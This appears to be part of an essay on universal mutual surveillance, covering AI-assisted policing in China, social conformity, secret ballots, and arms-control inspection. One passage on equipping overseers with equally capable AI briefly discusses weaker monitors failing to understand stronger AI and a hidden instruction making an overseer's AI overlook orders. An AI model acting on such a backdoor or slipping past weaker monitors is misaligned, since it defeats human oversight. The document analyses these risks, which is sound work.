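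Police forces that bought AI also hired fewer officers the following year, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks. This is a small step towards a state that depends on fewer people's cooperation. Two years after its first police contract in an area with recent unrest, a firm supplying the AI had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49 per cent. Some of this software was for commercial customers, but the government could also buy better surveillance from the same firms later.

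The study has important limits. The places where police bought AI were not chosen at random, and the records of unrest come from news reports about a country where the state controls the media. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

Xu argues that better information might lead a dictator to repress more people. Citizens who fear punishment hide their opinions, so a dictator cannot easily tell committed opponents from mildly dissatisfied people. The safest response is to keep most people content with welfare and public services so that they don't join the committed opponents in a protest. Once surveillance identifies those opponents, arresting them costs less than keeping everyone else content.

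Xu tested this theory on the Golden Shield, a Chinese police project that linked population databases with identity checks and internet monitoring, and later with street cameras. Some counties got the system before others, so Xu could compare changes in counties that had it with changes over the same years in counties that did not. About 40 prefectures had completed the first phase by 2005, and about 280 had not. For this phase, Xu used spending figures from 1994 to 2007 for about 2,860 counties. The second phase brought cameras to about 660 pilot counties in three waves, which took effect in 2008, 2010 and 2012. For this phase, Xu used records of 4,531 political detentions between 2006 and 2017.

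Results from both phases supported the theory. Spending on police and courts rose after the first phase, political detentions rose after the second, and local governments provided less welfare and fewer other public goods. Both measures of repression are imperfect, since police budgets also pay for fighting ordinary crime, and the detention records, which draw on lists from human rights groups, are incomplete. But past political arrests did not predict which counties got cameras early, so the government probably did not just put them where it already planned to arrest people.

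An open archive would make this strategy harder in one way, because governments could not hide repression if anyone could watch the arrests. According to Xu, authoritarian governments have reason to hide it, since visible repression can cause a backlash and teach people to conceal their views. But the archive would also reveal their opponents far more completely than the Golden Shield did, and in Xu's theory this information makes repression cheaper than welfare.

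Chen and Zhan argue in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?* that digital surveillance makes Chinese citizens more likely to follow routine rules, but that the effect fades as they get used to it and reassess the risk of disobeying. But if AI caught and punished nearly every offence, they would have less reason to think the risk was small.

### Giving overseers equally capable AI

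One remedy for unequal interpretation is to give courts, legislatures, opposition parties and the press AI as capable as the government's. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly recommends that many parties within and across countries keep their access to the most advanced AI. It also recommends spreading data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, so that no single government can cut off the others.

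*AGI and Lock-in* explains why overseers would need AI at least as capable as the AI they oversee, although it discusses a regime supervising its own AI. Testers that capable can notice clues that would reveal the test, and can recognise a harmful action. A less capable watcher might see everything a more capable AI did without understanding its purpose. The paper concludes that a dominant institution might have to ban any AI better than its own. A parliament that used last year's model to supervise a government with a newer one would face the problem that such a ban is meant to prevent.

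Delays would matter more if progress were accelerating. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives an invented example in which two economies follow the same ever-steeper growth curve, with one economy one period ahead. The leader is about 20 times larger at the end of the first period and about 150 times larger at the end of the second. If AI capability followed a similar curve, overseers who always received new models six months late would fall further behind with each release.

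Overseers might not need as much computing power as the government, because they have fewer people to watch. Suppose a ministry runs a million copies of an AI to monitor 50 million citizens, while a court runs 1,000 copies of the same AI to monitor 500 senior officials. The ministry has one copy for every 50 citizens, while the court has two for every official. The court would lose this advantage if the officials let the ministry's million copies make decisions for them, because it would then have to supervise those copies too.

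The overseers' AI would also have to be independent of the government's. If one company supplied both, a hidden instruction could make the overseers' AI overlook the orders it was supposed to catch. Buying from several suppliers and letting outside experts inspect how each model was trained would each reduce this risk.

Giving the same AI to every citizen would be more dangerous than giving it to a few dozen well-protected institutions, because some people might use it to design a virus or break into computer networks. If only the institutions had it, the public would have to rely on them to explain what the archive showed, but citizens could compare the explanations of a court, an opposition party and a newspaper, which they could not do if everyone used the government's AI.

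Overseers who understand a plot still need a way to stop it. A legislature that discovered a coup an hour before it began might have no soldiers to send against it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests countries could sign treaties that verifiably restrict what their automated militaries can do. A constitution could impose similar restrictions at home. For example, it could require automated forces to refuse orders that a court had ruled illegal, or to get approval from two separate institutions before a large operation. These rules would have to be in place before the army was automated, because a leader who already commanded a completely loyal force would have no reason to accept them.

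## Social norms, conformity and the loss of dissent

Courts and armies enforce only some of the rules people live by. Most people keep promises and return what they borrow at least partly because others would think less of them if they didn't. This pressure works only if others can find out what someone has done. Universal mutual surveillance would therefore strengthen this pressure, which keeps people honest but can also make them afraid to disagree.

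### How being seen sustains cooperation

Suppose someone can gain *g* by cheating once. If others find out, they treat the cheat worse from the next period onwards, at a cost of *L* per period. People care less about distant losses, so each further period of delay multiplies the loss by *d*, a number between 0 and 1. The later losses add up to *L*(*d* + *d*² + *d*³ + …), which equals *L* × *d*/(1−*d*). If the chance of detection is *p*, cheating does not pay as long as

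*g* ≤ *p* × *L* × *d*/(1−*d*).

With a gain of 10, a loss of 2 per period and *d* = 0.9, the later losses add up to 18, so the chance of detection must be at least 10/18, or about 0.56, to deter cheating. Cameras that raised it from 0.3 to 0.9 would deter someone who now cheats, but not someone with little stake in the future. If *d* is 0.5, perhaps because the cheat is about to leave town, the later losses add up to only 2, and even certain detection would not deter them. The people in Bostrom's apocalyptic residual are an extreme case.

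Deterrence also depends on who finds out about the cheating. If only the victim knows, and in a large city the cheat deals with the victim in one period out of 20, the cheat loses an average of 0.1 per period, and 0.9 in total instead of 18. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) describes two ways for a community to stay honest even though its members keep changing partners. In the first, every victim starts cheating others, so one offence eventually destroys trust everywhere. Fear of that collapse can keep patient people honest, but a single mistake can set it off. In the second, everyone carries a label showing whether they have behaved well, which a searchable archive would provide, and strangers punish only those with a bad label.

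The political scientists Alan Gerber, Donald Green and Christopher Larimer tested this kind of exposure before a primary election in Michigan in 2006. They sent some households a letter showing which household members and neighbours had voted in earlier elections, and said they would send an updated list afterwards. The only penalty for not voting was that the neighbours would know. Turnout was 37.8 per cent among people who got this letter and 29.7 per cent among those who got none. A letter that only reminded people of their civic duty raised turnout by less than two percentage points.

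### Enforcing bad norms

Punishment can sustain cruel or pointless rules as well as useful ones. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson made this point in *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups* (1992), using a model in which people can punish both those who break a rule and those who fail to punish rule-breakers. If the punishment is severe enough, this arrangement can sustain any behaviour, even one that benefits nobody.

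Mutual surveillance would make it much easier to punish people for failing to punish others. Suppose a town has decided to shun someone, and that ignoring an old friend in the street makes a resident worse off by 1. With the same figures as before, residents will go along with the shunning even if the chance of getting caught being kind is only 1/18, or about 6 per cent. At present, a resident can shun the friend in public and visit after dark. Visiting would be too risky if anyone could look it up.

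With better detection, milder penalties are also enough. If breaking a norm brings a gain of 10 and the chance of detection is 5 per cent, a group has to impose a loss of about 22 per period to deter it. If detection is certain, a loss of 1.1 per period is enough. A society could therefore give up some harsh punishments, which would be a real benefit. But groups that would never have been able to impose harsh punishments could enforce their preferences with cold looks and withheld invitations.

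In the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Enlightened surveillance?*, Stuart Armstrong lists possible benefits of total surveillance, including less crime, corruption and prejudice, but does not recommend it. One commenter replied that people had lived under something similar for most of history, in villages. The commenter argued that villages had no less crime and treated more things as crimes, such as sexual and religious transgressions, and that people gained their freedom only in the relative anonymity of cities. The commenter added that in Indian villages everyone can watch everyone, yet women, lower castes and religious minorities still suffer abuse.

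A commenter living in India answered that rural areas do have fewer thefts, rapes and muggings, and that this matters. Armstrong thought the comparison misleading, because villagers care what their neighbours do and people in cities mostly don't. Nobody in the exchange gave figures. Armstrong is right about cities as they are now, but a searchable archive could change them. If one person in 10,000 strongly objects to some harmless habit, a village of 500 will probably contain no such person, while a city of five million will contain about 500. Those 500 rarely come across anyone with the habit today, but with an archive they could find everyone who has it within hours.

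Privacy also protects bad norms. *Privacy, Power, and the Self* points out that marital rape was not a crime in most American states until the 1970s and 1980s, because the law treated marriage as a private matter, and that police often dismissed other domestic violence for the same reason. Cameras in homes would have exposed much of this violence, but they would have helped the victims only if the people watching objected, and many people in 1950 would not have objected.

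### Could hidden majorities find one another?

The economist Timur Kuran introduced the term preference falsification for misrepresenting one's views in public because of social or political pressure. He used it to explain why the revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe surprised almost everybody. Many people disliked their governments but hid it, which helped convince others who felt the same way that they were alone. When crowds began to gather, people discovered how many agreed with them, and governments that had looked secure fell within months.

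A small deterrent can keep people at home if they will join in only after enough others have. In Granovetter's crowd of 100, one person will start alone, the next waits for one other, and so on up to the last, who waits for 99. Deterring the first person therefore stops everyone. A scare that made everyone wait for one more person would have the same effect, since nobody would then go first.

Seeing one another's private opinions would help some crowds to protest but not others. Suppose each of 100 people would join a protest once 50 others had. Nobody starts, and to an outsider they all look content. If they could see how the others felt, they could agree to turn up together, and nobody would have to go first. In Granovetter's crowd of 100, one person would protest alone, the next needs one companion, the next needs two, and so on up to 99. If the person willing to protest alone is removed,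 the most cautious person still needs 99 companions but can have only 98. If that person stays at home, the next most cautious is also one short, and so on until nobody protests, even though they all know what the others think.

An experiment in Riyadh shows that hidden majorities exist and that learning about them can change what people do. In the study, published in 2020, Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott asked young married men whether women should be able to work outside the home. The great majority privately said yes, but they underestimated how many of the others agreed. The researchers told a random half of the men the true figure. Of those told, 32 per cent signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23 per cent of the rest.

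The Riyadh survey was anonymous, so the men learned the total without learning how any individual had answered. This weakens the case for mutual surveillance as a cure for preference falsification, because a trustworthy anonymous poll can reveal a hidden majority without exposing its members. However, a government that benefits from the silence may ban such polls. It could not easily keep the public from noticing mass discontent in an archive that was already open.

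A more basic problem is that cameras record what people say and do, which may not be what they think. East Germans who praised the party at work could still complain about it in the kitchen. If a camera had let the whole country watch the kitchen, many would have praised the party there too. Preference falsification would have been more complete, and the archive would have held a convincing record of public support.

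AI might detect feigned conformity from hesitations, glances and changes in pulse. This could reveal everyone's real opinions, and dissenters might discover that they are the majority. But dissenters are safe only once they know how numerous they are, and a government with better AI would find out before they did.

### Heretics everywhere

The LessWrong essay *The Transparent Society* predicts that an open society will have too many heretics for any orthodoxy to silence. Armstrong similarly argues that it is hard to ban cannabis if most people smoke it "and we have the tapes to prove it".

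The cannabis example works because the offenders are a majority with one offence in common, whereas most heresies are each shared by only a few people. Suppose there are 50 unpopular habits or opinions, each independently shared by 2 per cent of people. About 64 per cent of the population would then have at least one of them, but the heretics on any particular question would be outnumbered 49 to 1. Heretics would be safe only if they defended one another, and someone with an embarrassing secret may prefer to join the attack on somebody else's.

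A commenter on *The Transparent Society* doubts that exposure would lead to equal treatment, because people are hypocrites and may punish one person for something that everyone can see many others doing. Not noticing what was in plain view would become a valuable social skill. Another commenter says that members of online mobs often attack people under their own names and suffer nothing for it, presumably because they are better organised than their targets.

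People might also learn to disguise what they say. The first commenter expects secret languages and speech so indirect that any remark could pass for a coincidence, which would put autistic people at a serious disadvantage. The essay's author replies that obvious secret languages would be illegal, as covering a camera would be. Enforcing that ban would mean policing how people talk. Somebody would have to decide which conversations had a hidden meaning, and a joke or a private nickname might be mistaken for code.

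Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, once held a view close to the essay's. In a comment reproduced in moera-blog's *Vitalik Buterin on privacy*, he recalls thinking that in a well-run society "it's probably optimal that everyone sees everything". CryptoSlate's *Ethereum Founder Vitalik Buterin Shifts Stance on Privacy* dates the comment to May 2018. By then he believed that people need some privacy even in a perfectly fair and equal society. One reason was that internet mobs had got people fired for their political views. Another was his reading of the economist Robin Hanson on signalling, the things people do to impress others. He decided that privacy gives people space to do what makes them happy without considering how it looks.

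Nobody has tested these predictions on a whole society. A commenter on the essay suggests starting with a commune of volunteers who can all watch one another. The author replies that a close acquaintance had tried something like this, with inconclusive results, and that a small group probably could not justify making its recordings public, so its members would never face hostile strangers. The author also mentions Bridgewater, an investment firm known for recording its meetings. Its employees chose to work there and can go home in the evening, so their experience would be weak evidence about people who cannot choose whether to be watched or get away from it.

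### Evidence from the Stasi and from Wikipedia

The best evidence on how pervasive surveillance affects a society comes from East Germany. Its secret police, the Stasi, had roughly 90,000 full-time officers and 180,000 informers in a country of 16 million, or one officer or informer for every 59 people, according to *Privacy, Power, and the Self*. Many informers reported on members of their own families.

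Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch (2021), in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, studied whether the damage from Stasi surveillance outlasted the Stasi. Regional Stasi offices differed in how heavily they relied on informers, so they compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of regional borders. A simple comparison of heavily and lightly watched counties could have been misleading, because the Stasi might have sent more informers to places that were already distrustful. After reunification, people in counties where the Stasi had used more informers trusted strangers and institutions less. They also had lower incomes, a higher risk of unemployment and lower rates of self-employment.

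This is good evidence that one-way surveillance by secret informers does lasting harm, but its implications for mutual surveillance are less clear. East Germans had to wonder which of their friends was reporting on them. If everybody knew that everything was on record, nobody could betray a friend in that way, and people could check whether a stranger was honest before trusting them. But nobody could confide in a friend. Trust might rise in business and fall in friendship, and we cannot tell from the German study which change would be larger.

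Studies of chilling effects, in which people avoid lawful activities because someone may be watching, measure self-censorship more directly. In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden that revealed how much internet traffic American intelligence agencies were collecting. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, counted views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects over 32 months before and after the revelations. Views fell by about 20 per cent. They had been rising before June 2013 and declined afterwards, which suggests that the effect outlasted the initial shock. *Privacy, Power, and the Self* describes a similar fall in Google searches for sensitive terms.

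Page views are a rough measure because interest in terrorism also rises and falls with the news. Skipping an article about car bombs also doesn't mean giving up a political opinion. Still, these readers were doing nothing illegal, and a distant agency deterred them even though it would almost certainly never have looked at them individually. Under mutual surveillance, their employers and in-laws could also see what they read.

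Daragh Murray, Pete Fussey and colleagues have since interviewed people with more reason to be afraid, in Uganda and Zimbabwe. The interviewees described censoring themselves and becoming wary of whom they met. Such interviews can show how the fear works but not how common it is. Penney argued in 2022 that silence is only part of the effect, because people who feel watched also start to say and do what they think others expect. If he is right, counting missing page views understates the effect.

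It is uncertain how long such effects last. Chen and Zhan found that Chinese citizens' compliance faded as they got used to digital surveillance. *Privacy, Power, and the Self* recounts that the former East Germans whom the writer Anna Funder interviewed still measured every word decades later. The difference may lie in what happened to people who were careless. Someone can relax after learning that a camera rarely leads to a fine, but not after a brother goes to prison for a remark.

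Even without punishment, constant visibility might be tiring. The sociologist Erving Goffman compared social life to a theatre, where people perform on the front stage and recover or rehearse backstage. Under constant visibility they would have no backstage and would have to perform all the time. *Privacy, Power, and the Self* adds that adolescents need to try out beliefs and identities and drop them again without leaving a record. *The Transparent Society* treats this as less of a concern, because people in most tribes do most things in company and seem unharmed. But members of a tribe forget a teenager's foolish remark, whereas an employer could find a recording of it 20 years later.

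### Why some institutions need secrecy

The secret ballot is the clearest case of an institution that depends on people not being able to see what others do. *Secret Ballot* (Wakeling 2026) describes elections before 1856 as open, rowdy and sometimes deadly. That year the Australian colony of Victoria introduced printed ballots, booths and boxes. The rest of Australia copied the system, followed by other British colonies, the United States and Europe.

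Buterin's essay *Why I support privacy* (April 2025) explains why secret ballots matter. In a large election, a single vote has only a tiny chance of changing the result, while a bribe or a threat affects the voter for certain. Suppose each of 100,000 voters has a one in 100,000 chance of deciding who becomes mayor. If the better candidate would be worth $10,000 to a voter, voting for that candidate is worth ten cents to her. A $20 bribe is worth 200 times as much. With a secret ballot, she can take the $20 and vote as she likes, so nobody has much reason to offer it.

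For a secret ballot to work, voters must be unable to prove how they voted, even if they want to. Carleton College notes that a voter should not have a personal record of her vote, because someone could force her to show it. A camera in the booth would create such a record for every voter. Hacking Distributed's *On-Chain Vote Buying and the Rise of Dark DAOs* (2018) describes how votes could easily be bought in the online voting systems of cryptocurrencies, where voters create their own digital keys. The same methods could force people to vote a certain way.

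Votes may be exposed even if cameras are kept out of the booth. In *Officials must rebuild public confidence in electoral procedures* (Glover, 2026), a voter in Georgia describes learning that his ballot was not secret. A researcher had used an AI tool and public documents to match voters in the state with their ballots. *B-Privacy* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2025) finds that in organisations where people with more tokens have more votes, the raw totals often reveal individual choices too. If three members hold 60, 25 and 15 votes and a proposal passes by 75 to 25, everyone knows how each of them voted.

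In an open society, AI could also guess a person's vote from years of conversations. This guess would be less dangerous than a record of the vote, because it wouldn't depend on which box she actually ticked, so someone trying to buy her vote couldn't use it to check whether she had delivered it. But a government could still punish people for being likely to support the opposition, and its opponents would then have to act like supporters everywhere except in the voting booth.

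Buterin thinks much else in society depends on privacy in the same way. BlockTempo, summarising the essay, lists judges' rulings, government procurement and content moderation. A judge who must decide a case against a gang is safer if the gang cannot watch the panel deliberate. In a sealed-bid auction for a bridge contract, a company that could do the job for $80 million might bid $85 million for fear of being undercut, but if it can see that its only rival has bid $100 million, it will bid $99 million. Bids need to stay secret only until the bidding closes, whereas a ballot has to stay secret for good, because someone could take revenge on the voter years later.

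These examples do not show that officials should generally work in private. Legislators vote in public because they act for other people, who need to know what they did, whereas voters act for themselves and can vote in secret. Judges are somewhere in between, so most countries keep their deliberations private but publish the reasons for their decisions. Buterin himself accepts some limits on secrecy. For example, he would ban non-compete clauses, partly because employees who change jobs spread what their companies know.

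He supports the broader argument with cooperative game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what groups can gain by acting together. His 2020 essay *Coordination, Good and Bad* explains that many such games have no stable outcome, because some group can always do better by breaking away. Suppose three people divide $100 by majority vote. If two agree to take $50 each, the third can offer one of them $60 and keep $40. The person now left with nothing can then make a better offer, and the cycle never ends. Secret votes make such deals harder to enforce, since nobody can check whether a partner kept the bargain. If everyone could see everything, any group could hold its members to any deal.

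The best reply to Buterin is that openness would also expose vote-buying. A politician who paid 50,000 people $20 each would have to do it in front of the whole country, and the police could arrest everyone involved. Openness is a much weaker defence against unspoken threats. If a town's largest employer can see how its staff voted, it can promote only those who voted its way and give an innocent explanation for each promotion. Openness offers no protection if the party making the threats controls the police.

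### Laws written for a world with gaps

Legislators usually set penalties assuming that most offences will go unpunished. If a driver who speeds has a one in 500 chance of getting a $200 fine, each offence costs 40 cents on average. Someone who speeds twice a day on 250 working days commits 500 offences a year and pays about $200. If cameras caught every offence and the fine stayed the same, that driver would pay $100,000. To keep the same deterrent, legislators would have to cut the fine to 40 cents.

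Thousands of laws would need this kind of revision, and many have no obvious equivalent of a 40-cent fine. An author's comment under *The Transparent Society* tentatively cites the rule against unwarranted searches as a sign that legislators did not expect police to enforce most laws inside the home. Until legislators revised those laws, prosecutors could charge almost anyone, including a government's critics, without inventing evidence. Critics could use an open archive to show that thousands of others had done the same thing without being charged, but they would need a court willing to consider that defense.

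Better detection could also make laws less intrusive. Armstrong notes that many restrictions exist because the authorities cannot tell harmless conduct from harmful. Companies lock digital files against all copying, for instance, because they cannot see who is making a backup and who is selling pirated copies. If they could, they would need to stop only the sellers. Airports could do without searches if nobody had the privacy to build a bomb.

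Complete enforcement could prevent people from finding out that a law is wrong. The cryptographer Moxie Marlinspike argued in 2013 that voters could hardly have decided to legalise cannabis or same-sex marriage if the police had caught everyone who used the drug or had a gay relationship while these were crimes. Armstrong draws nearly the opposite lesson, crediting greater visibility with some of the growth in tolerance of homosexuality.

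Both views can be true if visibility helps a minority only after it has had time to form in private. *Privacy, Power, and the Self* describes Mary Gray's research on gay and transgender teenagers in the rural United States, who used the early internet to try out identities under false names and learn that they were not alone. Later generations could be open partly because earlier ones had been able to hide. Universal mutual surveillance would make each new minority visible from its first member, when it is easiest to suppress.

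As a safeguard, a commenter on Armstrong's post proposed keeping recordings out of court except in cases of serious crime, such as murder and rape. Armstrong doubted that the rule would last. An innocent person accused of a lesser crime would beg the judge to play the recording that proved she was elsewhere, and the judge would find it hard to refuse. The law could let only the accused open the recordings, but then refusing to open them would look like an admission of guilt.

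## Inspection and agreements between rival states

No court can order a foreign government to show its surveillance recordings. Every country could watch its own people perfectly and still go to war with its neighbours. Bostrom therefore treats the inability to stop lone attackers and the lack of a reliable way to settle disputes between states as separate weaknesses. Putting his High-tech Panopticon in every country would make it possible to stop lone attackers, but states would still have no reliable way to settle their disputes.

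Domestic surveillance might make conflict between states worse, as Bostrom recognises. A government that can identify the organisers of every anti-war march risks less by starting an unpopular war. It can also catch foreign spies and the officials who talk to them, which leaves its rivals less certain about its plans. Letting rival states observe each other would reduce this uncertainty, and political scientists have worked out in some detail why that could prevent wars.

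### Secrets as a cause of war

War is puzzling if leaders are rational, because it destroys things that the two sides could have shared. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, uses the example of two states dividing $100. Either can choose war, which costs each $20 and gives the winner everything. If each has an even chance of winning, war is worth $30 to each, so both should prefer any division that gives each more than $30.

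Two rival states may fail to agree because they disagree about who would win a war. Suppose they are dividing $100, and fighting would cost each of them $20. If each is certain of victory, each values war at $80, and $100 cannot satisfy both. If they are only somewhat overconfident, a deal is still possible, because fighting would cost them $40 in total. Their estimates of their own chances of winning can add up to as much as 140 per cent, for example 70 per cent each.

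Fearon argues that fully rational leaders with the same information would make the same estimate of how a war would go, so any disagreement must come from something only one side knows, such as its battle plans or how long its people would put up with a war. He accepts that real analysts can draw different conclusions from the same facts, because war is complicated. Openness would remove the secrets but leave these differences in analysis, which could be large if one side had much better AI.

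Leaders can also misjudge how much the other side dreads war. Suppose that state A can seize part of the $100, and state B must then accept the loss or fight. Each would win half the time, and war would cost A $20. A fearful B, for whom war would cost $40, would accept as little as $10. A tough B, for whom it would cost $10, would hold out for $40. If A takes $60, B accepts either way. If A takes $90, a tough B fights, which leaves A with $30 on average. If A thinks B is 70 per cent likely to be fearful, taking $90 yields $72 on average, so A takes it and runs a 30 per cent risk of war. If A could see what B would tolerate, A would take exactly that much and nobody would fight.

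The numbers are invented, but the example follows the structure of Fearon's model, and it also shows who might lose from openness. If A thought there was only a 40 per cent chance that B was fearful, it would take the safe $60, and a fearful B would keep $40. If A could see that B was fearful, B would keep only $10. Since there would have been no war anyway, openness would only have let A bully B into giving up another $30.

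B cannot solve the problem by announcing that it will fight, because a bluffer would say the same. In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warning had little effect in Berlin. States can make a threat more believable by taking a step that a bluffer would be less willing to take, such as mobilising troops, but this can cause the war it was meant to prevent.

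Surveillance is better for counting soldiers than for judging whether a state will fight. With an open archive, the Germans could have watched the tsar's ministers deliberate, which would have helped if the ministers had kept speaking freely. But people who know a rival is listening have the same reason to bluster in a cabinet meeting as in a dispatch. They may also not know what they would do until they have to decide.

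Fearon's other main explanation is that states cannot trust one another to keep a bargain. Inspection is more clearly useful here, because if a state promises not to build a weapon and its rival can check, the rival can respond before the weapon is finished. Inspection is less useful against a state that keeps its promise while it is weak and openly breaks it once it is strong.

### How much openness an agreement can bear

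States rarely agree to limit their weapons. In 2016 they spent about $2.7 trillion on their militaries, mostly free of agreed limits. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) point out that a state can prove it is not arming by letting its rival inspect it. They argue that agreements are still rare because inspectors learn more than whether a state is cheating. Someone who searches a military base for banned missiles also learns how to attack the base.

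An agreement therefore has to satisfy two conditions. The first is that cheating must not pay. Suppose a state that cheats spends *k* and has a chance *λ* of finishing the weapon before its rival can react. The weapon would bring a gain of *G* compared with what the state would get if its rival caught and punished it. By cheating, the state risks losing the benefits of the agreement, *S*, either because the rival detects the attempt, with probability *τ*, or because the finished weapon gives it away. Leaving out the discount on future gains, the state keeps its promise if

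*k* + [*λ* + *τ*(1−*λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λ* × *G*.

With *k* = 1, *λ* = 0.2, *S* = 20 and *G* = 60, the chance of detection has to be at least 44 per cent. If spies and satellites already provide that chance, the two sides can make what Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal, in which neither has to admit inspectors. If they provide only 30 per cent, the state has to open up further.

The second condition is that the rival must prefer keeping the agreement to attacking with the help of what it learns. Suppose the agreement is worth 50 to the rival and an attack would be worth 30 at the present level of openness. If each further ten percentage points of detection adds 4 to the value of attacking, the rival will keep the agreement until detection passes 80 per cent, so any level between 44 and 80 per cent meets both conditions. But if each ten points adds 20, the rival will prefer to attack once detection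 passes 40 per cent. No level then meets both conditions, and the two states go on arming although both would be better off with a deal.

Universal mutual surveillance would bring the chance of detection close to 100 per cent for everything, which would satisfy any need for verification but reveal more than is safe wherever military secrets matter. Coe and Vaynman expect agreements between open societies to be easier, since so much about them is already public. A closed rival is harder to deal with. During the Cold War, American officials believed that openness put their country at a disadvantage, so they pressed for inspections, which the Soviet Union resisted. If two rivals opened up completely at the same time, each would learn the other's weak points and perhaps neither would gain overall, unless whoever struck first could destroy what it had seen.

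### What states have been willing to show

The naval treaties between the world wars worked for over a decade without inspectors. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident that it would hear about any large violation. Limits on military aircraft would have required inspections, because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Britain refused inspections. Its stocks of war material were so low that ministers feared France would stop believing in the British promise to defend it against Germany if inspections revealed them.

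Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. According to Coe and Vaynman, it had reason to fear them, because American intelligence had penetrated earlier inspection teams while trying to help Saddam Hussein's opponents overthrow him. The office that had hidden the weapons programmes also ran his personal security, so inspectors could not examine the programmes without learning how to reach him. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of guilt. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the 2003 war would not have happened without this trade-off between openness and Saddam's security. That is probably too strong, because removing him had been official American policy since 1998, but the case does show that a government protecting its leader can appear to be hiding weapons.

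It also weakens an obvious remedy, which is to let a neutral agency inspect and report only whether a state is complying. Each side would have to trust that the agency was impartial and that the other side's spies had not infiltrated it.

Cold War negotiators found ways to lower the risk. Talks in 1964 on freezing the number of missiles failed, but similar talks succeeded in 1972, because by then each side could use satellites to count the other's fixed missile silos. The 1987 INF Treaty banned land-based missiles of intermediate range, which moved on trucks and could escape detection by satellite. The United States first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it could not accept them at its own factories. The final treaty allowed inspectors only at selected sites. At one Soviet factory, a sensor showed whether a missile leaving the gate was of the banned type without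 revealing the design of the permitted ones.

These arms races account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. Coe and Vaynman show that the trade-off mattered in each. But they chose the cases themselves, and domestic politics or hostility could also have blocked some of the agreements.

Nuclear inspections in Iran followed the same pattern. The 2015 agreement gave inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency extensive access to reactors and enrichment plants, which are large and take a long time to produce bomb material. It did not give them routine access to military bases, where their reports might have helped an enemy choose targets. The United States left the agreement in 2018, although the agency had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, including two enrichment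 plants that inspectors had visited for years. Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency. The inspections detected what they were designed to detect, but they could not keep the United States in the agreement or protect the sites from attack.

President Eisenhower proposed mutual observation flights in 1955, but the Soviet Union rejected them as spying. The Open Skies Treaty, which took effect in 2002, allowed members to fly unarmed aircraft over one another's entire territory at a few days' notice. The treaty limited their cameras to details of about 30 centimetres or larger, and every member could buy copies of the pictures, including members without satellites. The United States left in 2020, complaining that Russia restricted flights over Kaliningrad and near Georgia, and Russia left a year later. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* lists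 Open Skies and the INF Treaty among the abandoned agreements that had made the rivals more predictable to each other.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and up to 18 inspections a year. Satellite images show how many silos and submarines a country has, but not how many warheads each missile carries, so inspectors checked in person. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty's transparency arrangements in 2023, a year after invading Ukraine.

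The treaty expired in February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. When the six months were up, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that there was no dialogue. Moscow had offered to keep the main limits for the time being, while Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. DeCamp (2026), in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, reported the Kremlin spokesman's complaint in late September that talks should have begun "yesterday". In a more upbeat report for the Russian state outlet Sputnik in November, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, Blinova (2026) wrote that the American, Chinese and Russian presidents had agreed in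 Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks, but such a statement limits no weapons and gives inspectors nothing to check.

### Whether satellites have kept the peace

Satellites are the closest thing rival states have to mutual surveillance. Each side knows that the other is watching, and neither can easily stop it. Muszyński-Sulima (2023), in *Cold War in Space*, argues that satellites ended the early Cold War's shortage of intelligence. In the late 1950s, many American officials feared that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles. By September 1961, after studying satellite photographs, they estimated that it had between 10 and 25 launchers.

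In *Spying from Space* (2021), the political scientists Bryan Early and Erik Gartzke tested how reconnaissance satellites affect war, using records of which countries had them and of military disputes from 1950 to 2010. In their summary for the Lowy Institute, they report that countries with satellites were significantly less likely to suffer an attack in a major dispute, after allowing for power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries. They think the main reason is that an attacker who cannot achieve surprise has less to gain.

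Open surveillance might be safer than secret spying. A state that has secretly found a gap in its rival's defences is tempted to exploit it, because revealing the gap would let the rival close it. If both sides know about an advantage that the weaker one cannot quickly remove, the weaker one is more likely to make concessions.

The finding fits Fearon's theory, but it is hard to be sure satellites were the cause. The first three countries to have them were the United States, the Soviet Union and China, and all three also had nuclear weapons, which are themselves a strong deterrent to attack. Most of the data also come from a period when few countries had satellites. Early and Gartzke's test of commercial imagery, which anyone can buy, also pointed towards less aggression, but it covered only about ten years.

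Shortly before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Gartzke and Early wrote in Good Authority that Russia could not hide its build-up, and that the size of the force it would need without surprise might make President Putin hesitate. They added that satellites show what an army is doing but not why. Many observers thought Putin was bluffing, but he invaded. Gartzke and Early later wrote in 360info that even a good deterrent sometimes fails, as security cameras do against brazen criminals.

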